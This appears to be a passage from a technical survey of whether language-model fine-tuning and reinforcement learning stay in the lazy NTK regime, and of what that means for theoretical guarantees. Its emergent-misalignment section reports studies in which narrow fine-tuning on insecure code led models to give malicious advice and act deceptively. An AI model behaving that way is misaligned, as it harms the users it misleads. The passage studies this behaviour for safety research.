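Suppose the teacher's mean squared error is 0.20 and the linearised student's misfit is 0.08. If the other conditions of the misfit theorem hold, the linearised student's error is at most 0.12. Let η be the root-mean-square difference between the real student and the linearised one on new inputs. By the triangle inequality, the real student's error is at most

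(√0.12 + η)².

For η = 0.05, this is about 0.157. The promised gain disappears when η reaches √0.20 − √0.12, or about 0.101.

A developer would normally measure the misfit of the real student, not the linearised one, which weakens the bound. If the real student's misfit is 0.08 and η = 0.05, the linearised student's misfit could be as low as (√0.08 − 0.05)², or about 0.054. The bound on the real student's error is then 0.186, and the guaranteed gain disappears when η reaches about 0.060.

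| Difference η | Bound if the linearised student's misfit is 0.08 | Bound if the real student's misfit is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.02 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| 0.05 | 0.157 | 0.186 |
| 0.10 | 0.199 | 0.258 |

When the gain is smaller, a smaller difference can cancel the guarantee. If the linearised student's misfit were 0.01 instead of 0.08, a difference of about 0.011 would be enough.

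The accuracies that Malladi and colleagues report give a rough idea of how large η can be, although their models trained on correct labels. On QNLI, the fine-tuned model was 13.8 points more accurate than the linearised one, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.8% of the test questions. If each yes-or-no answer counts as 1 or 0, η is at least √0.138, or about 0.37, far above the limit of 0.101. Even on SST-2, one of the tasks with the clearest kernel behaviour, the 0.7-point difference implies an η of at least 0.084.

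## How far current post-training moves a model's features

The clearest tests of lazy fine-tuning so far used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure models with billions of weights and find that reinforcement learning usually changes the features and the kernel much less than supervised fine-tuning does. But these studies report averages over sampled inputs, and each of their measures can miss changes that would violate a theorem's assumptions.

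### What each measure can miss

Researchers measure how much the NTK changes during training by the relative change in each entry or by kernel alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrices before and after training, treated as vectors. Kernel alignment ignores scale. For example, when the earlier two-weight network learns a slope of 4, its kernel goes from 2xx′ to 8xx′, so every entry grows by 300% but the alignment is exactly 1.

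Ignoring scale is partly justified. With squared loss and very small steps, if the kernel grows only in scale, the predictions follow the same path faster and training ends at the same function. But two kernel matrices can differ considerably even when their alignment is slightly below 1. At 0.98, they differ by about 20% of their size after the best rescaling, and at 0.92 by 39%.

To compare the features themselves with principal angles, researchers record each model's activations on many inputs and find the k directions in which those activations vary most. These directions span a subspace, and the mean principal angle measures how far one model's subspace has turned from the other's. The angle stays at zero if two features swap places within the subspace, although a linear head trained on the original model would then read the wrong one. It also leaves out directions with little variance,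 which may matter only for unusual inputs.

Weight change is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In the two-weight network with v = 10 and b = 0.1, raising the slope from 1 to 2 moves b to about 0.2 and barely moves v. The feature b·x doubles even though the weights change by only 1%.

A crosscoder is a small network used to find individual features that two models share. It learns one dictionary of sparsely active features for both models, and each feature has a separate output vector for each model. A score compares the lengths of a feature's two vectors. It is 0.5 if they are equally long, near 1 if the feature exists almost only in the tuned model, and near 0 if it exists almost only in the base model. The score does not measure direction, so a feature along (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the tuned one gets 0.5 and counts as fully shared, even though a probe fitted to the base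 model could not detect it in the tuned one.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers with an automatic check, such as comparing them with known solutions. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) linearised six public models around the checkpoints their training started from. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model's output probabilities and those of its linearisation.

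| Trained model | Starting checkpoint | Training | KL divergence from linearised model | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
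| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | Qwen3-4B | RLVR, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |

The linearised models are useless approximations of the two supervised models. This conflicts with the common view that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linearised. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) refers to recent evidence for that view, and Nguyen and colleagues repeat it for supervised fine-tuning before reporting results that contradict it. In support of it they cite, among other works, a paper by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, who used a penalty to make training lazy.

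The table also shows that the share of weights changed is a poor guide to a model's distance from its linearisation. Supervised training left a larger share of weights unchanged in Klear-Reasoner than RLVR did in DeepScaleR, but Klear-Reasoner is much further from its linearisation.

The low figures for RLVR are harder to interpret than the high ones for supervised training. If reinforcement learning barely changed a model's probabilities, almost any approximation would have a low divergence from the trained model, including the starting model. The comparison omits the divergence between the starting and trained models, so it is unclear what share of the change the linearisation captures.

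Even the low figures are too large to preserve a guarantee. An average KL divergence of D limits the root-mean-square difference in the probability of any next-token event to √(D/2), which is about 0.145 for the lowest figure, 0.042. In the earlier weak-to-strong example, a difference of 0.101 was enough to remove the promised gain. The real difference may be well below 0.145, but we can't tell from the divergence alone. Small differences per token can also add up over a long response.

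Nguyen and colleagues measured the kernel directly in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 256 inputs and the gradients of the feedforward layers. The relative changes in its entries clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning but spread much more widely after supervised fine-tuning. Principal angles in several models showed the same contrast.

The supervised and reinforcement-learning runs in these comparisons differ in more than the training method. DeepSeek's supervised model, for example, came from a large distillation run, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset for both methods, training all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each. The paper's crosscoders gave most features a score near 0.5 under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning also produced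 many features with scores above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number near 0. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most distinctive features at successive checkpoints. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of them appeared early and stayed. Under reinforcement learning, the lists hardly overlapped until late in training, which the researchers interpret as continuing turnover. However, they trained a separate crosscoder at each checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere that separately trained crosscoders may learn different dictionaries, so some of the apparent turnover could come from differences between the crosscoders.

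### The effect of the learning rate

Supervised fine-tuning can also move features by very different amounts, depending on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. Models trained at higher rates had larger principal angles from the base model and scored lower on six general tasks.

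Rofin and colleagues traced this to individual steps early in training. Doubling the step size roughly doubled the rotation of the features but less than doubled the reduction in loss. If the doubled step reduced the loss by 1.6 times as much, for example, reaching the same loss would take 25% more total rotation.

They describe the runs with low learning rates as lazy because the features rotated less, but small rotations don't show that a linearised model would make the same predictions. Even so, their result means part of the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning could come from the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, used a learning rate of only 0.000001 in their reinforcement-learning runs.

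### A median kernel alignment of 0.980

Kowsher and Chen report one of the highest kernel similarities for supervised fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and compared kernels at five token positions in four layers. The kernel alignment was at least 0.95 everywhere, with a median of 0.980. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was between 0.92 and 0.97, and nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs.

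These runs passed gradients through only the last 100 token positions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes them through the whole sequence. The restriction seems to matter, since training on ARC-Challenge with it lowered accuracy on four other benchmarks by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for full-sequence fine-tuning. The kernels also appear to be inner products of hidden states, not of weight gradients as in the full NTK. Kowsher and Chen say their results "do not establish exact laziness" and use the theory as a guide to design.

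A high alignment may also reflect what all inputs have in common. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the features of different samples in Pythia-2.8B had a mean of 0.606 and a standard deviation of 0.085. Two large kernel matrices whose entries had this mean and spread would have an alignment of about 0.98 even if their variations around the mean were unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.80 for Qwen2.5-3B, where the similarities vary more. Neither model is LLaMA-3-8B, but these results show that an alignment of 0.98 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Subtracting the average feature vector before computing the alignment would make the test more demanding.

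*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports even higher alignments, above 0.99, for fine-tuned language models whose kernels changed in size. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing feature directions, and they treat the remaining change as a controllable perturbation. At an alignment of 0.99, that change can still be 14% of the kernel's size.

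### Straight training paths and rotated weights

Weights that change linearly over training steps are easy to confuse with lazy training, but the two are different. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a straight line fit each weight over the course of training. In models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained with RLVR, the typical R² was above 0.7 for both the weights and the log-probabilities of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning of one of the same base models, the R² for weights was mostly around 0.4.

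A straight path over time doesn't mean that the output is linear in the weights. Suppose both weights of the two-weight network move at constant speed from 1 to 2. The slope then rises from 1 to 4. A straight-line fit against time has an R² of 1 for each weight and 0.99 for the slope, but the linearised model still misses a third of the slope's rise.

Wang and colleagues argue that small updates don't explain the straight paths, because even weights that changed by more than 5% had an average R² above 0.7. They attribute the pattern to noisy rewards, whose random effects cancel out over many steps and leave a steady drift. Their theorem assumes lazy training to derive this drift, so the straight paths are consistent with lazy training but don't establish that it occurred.

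He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked at weight matrices instead of training paths. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into input directions, output directions and the factors by which the matrix stretches each input direction. They found that instruction tuning and distillation multiplied nearly all the main stretching factors by about the same amount and turned the input and output directions together. They report the same pattern after reinforcement learning.

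In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing the stretching factors with rescaled ones from the base model left accuracy on the GSM8K math problems at about 85%. Undoing the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to 0%, and applying the other side's rotation to that side brought it back to 84.5%. He and Cao conclude that most of what a model learns in post-training is stored in the rotations.

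But a large rotation can come from a small weight change. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with stretching factors of 1.00 and 0.99 changes the matrix by 1% but rotates its input and output directions by 32°. Undoing that rotation on only the input or output side changes the matrix by about 55%. The fall to 0% shows that the two sides have to match, but it doesn't measure how far post-training moved the features.

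### Longer runs and new abilities

The evidence for lazy reinforcement learning is weakest where training enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on only the hardest mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearised approximation began to fail. They counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 128 attempts. The trained model solved a growing share of the problems that the base model had failed in every attempt, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones, and the share it solved overall fell.

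At 512 steps, training on hard problems slightly raised the share of OlympiadBench problems solved within 128 attempts, from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on the full dataset lowered it to 67.9%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems lowered the share from 61.0% to 57.8%, but training on the full dataset lowered it much more, to 50.4%.

Shorter reinforcement learning runs mostly make existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. About 86% of the increase in feature activity came in the first 50 steps, when most of the change was in formatting. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. The study tracked a fixed dictionary of features, so it would have missed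 any new ones.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports larger gains in a controlled study. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It first became more reliable at simple steps, then combined them into valid shortcuts that it reused. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers helped early, but the gains levelled off.

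New abilities alone don't rule out lazy training, because a linearised model can also learn functions that the starting model didn't compute. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the linearised model solves the same new problems. The breakdown Nguyen and colleagues observed suggests it may not, at least after long training on hard problems.

Their linearisation tests also go no higher than 8 billion parameters, and most treat reinforcement learning as a separate stage. Many developers use supervised fine-tuning first, and *K2-Horizon* uses it again at the end. Even if the reinforcement-learning stage is lazy, the final model may be far from the linearisation of the pretrained one. A lazy-regime theorem could at best cover that one stage, starting from its initial checkpoint.

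### A constant kernel does not mean frozen features

Even perfectly lazy training would differ from training a linear probe. When the feature doubles in the example with v = 10 and b = 0.1, the kernel at x = 1 stays at about 100 and the linearised model is nearly exact. The output weight contributes only b² = 0.01 to that kernel, so almost all of it comes from training the feature. A probe would keep b at 0.1 and have to raise v to 20 to produce the same output.

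Tomihari shows a similar difference in a language model. He ran reinforcement learning on Pythia-2.8B in two stages, using a public reward model for the scores. Training only the output layer raised the reward very little, while training all the layers afterwards raised it substantially. The part of the kernel that a probe uses therefore accounted for little of the gain.

One reason, according to his theory, is that when only the output layer changes, an update from one context affects another in proportion to the similarity of their features. If all these similarities are non-negative, rewarding a token in one context raises that token's score more than any other token's in every context. Even unrelated samples had similar features, so the output layer had difficulty learning what to do in one context without affecting others.

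Training the output layer first sped up the later stage, but for a different reason than in supervised LP-FT. Tomihari found that the first stage mostly changed the weights for tokens related to document structure, such as the end-of-text marker. It didn't reduce feature movement or make the output weights much larger.

### Emergent misalignment

A low average change in features would be reassuring, even without a theorem, if small changes in features always caused small changes in behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this because training on a narrow task changes behaviour far outside it. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without being asked to. The models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated prompts. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure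 code requested for teaching purposes.

Later work suggests that this training strengthens features the model already had. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on particular prompts before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterward. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions.

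*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training a LoRA on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B concentrated the weight change along an existing direction associated with a misaligned persona, at 3.7 times the rate expected by chance. The update from full fine-tuning was much more diffuse. An attempt to reproduce the broad misalignment from a low-rank part of that update was inconclusive, so the LoRA result may not explain full fine-tuning.

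A shift along such a direction can be small on average and still change an answer. Suppose an activation vector has length 1, and training adds 0.1 in a perpendicular direction that controls whether the model gives harmful advice. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.995. If later layers multiply that component by 50, the log-odds of a harmful answer rise by 5, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 60%.

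Shi and colleagues found a beneficial change that was similarly concentrated. They identified 50 features that reinforcement learning had strengthened in Qwen3-4B-Base across five general tasks, then tested them on questions that only the trained model answered correctly. Switching the features off made the trained model fail 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the task. Amplifying them in the base model let it answer 21% to 38% correctly.

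A constant kernel wouldn't prevent broad changes like these either. In a lazy model, a training step on insecure code changes the answer to an unrelated question in proportion to the kernel between the two inputs. If the inputs share a strong tangent feature, narrow training will have broad effects even though the kernel doesn't change. These effects are easier to calculate in a lazy model.

### Rare inputs

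Average similarity is even less informative about rare inputs. Suppose a kernel matrix covers 1,000 inputs with perpendicular features of length 1, so it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If training then gives one input the same features as another, as with the merged responses A and B in the reward-learning example, the alignment between the old and new matrices is still 0.999.

A sample may also miss the affected inputs. If training badly changes the kernel for 0.1% of inputs, a random sample of 256 has a 77% chance of containing none of them.

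Guarantees about average error can tolerate such changes. If the answer to one input in 10,000 flips from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square difference η is 0.01. In the earlier weak-to-strong example, this raises the bound on the student's error only from 0.120 to 0.127. But a guarantee that a model will refuse a particular harmful request fails if the answer to that request flips. And if a reward model overrates a rare response, policy training can make that response common. Ruling out such failures requires a bound on how much the output can change for every relevant input, which an average over sampled inputs can't provide.
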